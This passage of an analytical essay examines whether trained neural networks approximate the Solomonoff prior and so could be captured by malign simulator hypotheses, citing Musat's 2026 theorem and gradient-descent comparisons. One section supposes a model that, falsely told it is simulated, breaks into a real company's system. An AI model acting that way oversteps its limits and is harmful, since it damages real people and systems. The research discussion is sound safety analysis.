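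Real networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts in whatever direction reduces the error. A commenter on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* thinks this is typically completely different from Bayesian updating, because each change depends only on the neighbourhood of the current weights. Mingard and colleagues found that the two methods usually lead to similar functions in their small system, and they cite an earlier comparison that found the same for many datasets and network designs.

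That agreement concerns the functions networks usually learn, and a malign hypothesis would be an unusual one. Gradient descent seems particularly unlikely to find a program that simulates a civilisation, because such a program predicts nothing until all its parts work, so small improvements wouldn't lead to it. Even a little general reasoning ability, however, helps with many predictions. If simulators ever influence a trained network, they will probably do so through its ability to reason about them.

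A newer theorem links one type of network more closely to the Solomonoff prior. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and have a memory that grows as they run. Training often includes a penalty that keeps weights small. Musat proves that if the shortest program for a function takes K bits, the smallest total weight of such a network computing it is close to K/log₂K for large K, measured in units of the smallest weight allowed. For a program of a million bits, that is about 50,000 units.

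The penalty on weights doesn't depend on how many times the network repeats its layer. A short program that runs for a very long time therefore counts as simple, as it does under the Solomonoff prior. In practice, developers have to run the network to train it, which limits how slow it can be.

Musat's theorem describes the best possible network, which training may never reach. The theorem is also too imprecise to settle a contest with simulators. It shows that the best network compresses the data almost as well as the best program, in that the ratio of the two lengths approaches 1. At a length of a million bits, a network could be 10,000 bits worse than the best program and still be within 1 per cent, and that gap is far larger than the 30 to 40 bits Xu guesses for the anthropic update.

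Random weights don't behave like random programs in these networks either. Musat considers networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. As the networks grow, either almost none of them have small total weight or almost none ever produce output. Musat calls these results preliminary and leaves open whether another way of choosing the weights would bring the two priors closer.

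Training also produces a single network, while a Solomonoff learner takes a weighted vote among hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses have all the weight and the malign one is 1 bit behind. It gets a third of the vote in a Solomonoff learner, but a method that always keeps only the higher-weighted hypothesis would discard it. If the malign hypothesis were 1 bit ahead, it would have two-thirds of the vote in the Solomonoff learner and complete control under the other method.

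Together these results support a bias towards simplicity, which is one of Kosoy's three conditions. They don't show that trained networks have Cartesian hypotheses. A language model might represent the world from outside, even though its training score depends only on the text it receives, which makes the task look Cartesian. The results also don't measure whether a network can work out what distant civilisations want.

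### Models that are told they are in a simulation

A model could act on a false belief that it is in a simulation even if no simulators are involved. Suppose testers tell a model that its surroundings are simulated, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The model might then break into a real company's system because it thinks nothing there is real.

The belief would have come from the testers' instructions, and the model could adopt it without any theory of other worlds, so this wouldn't be influence by outside simulators.

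The model would mistakenly act as though its actions had no real consequences, whereas a captured learner in the malign-prior argument acts as though simulators will reward or punish it. Betting as though the world is real, as Matolcsi does, would help in both cases.

No experiment has tested whether a trained network gives any weight to the hypothesis that agents in another world choose its data, or whether that weight grows as the network reasons better. Nor has anyone shown that such a hypothesis changed any prediction. The networks in which researchers have measured a bias towards simplicity were too small to represent simulators. In models large enough to reason about simulators, nobody has measured the bias to within the few dozen bits on which the argument may depend.
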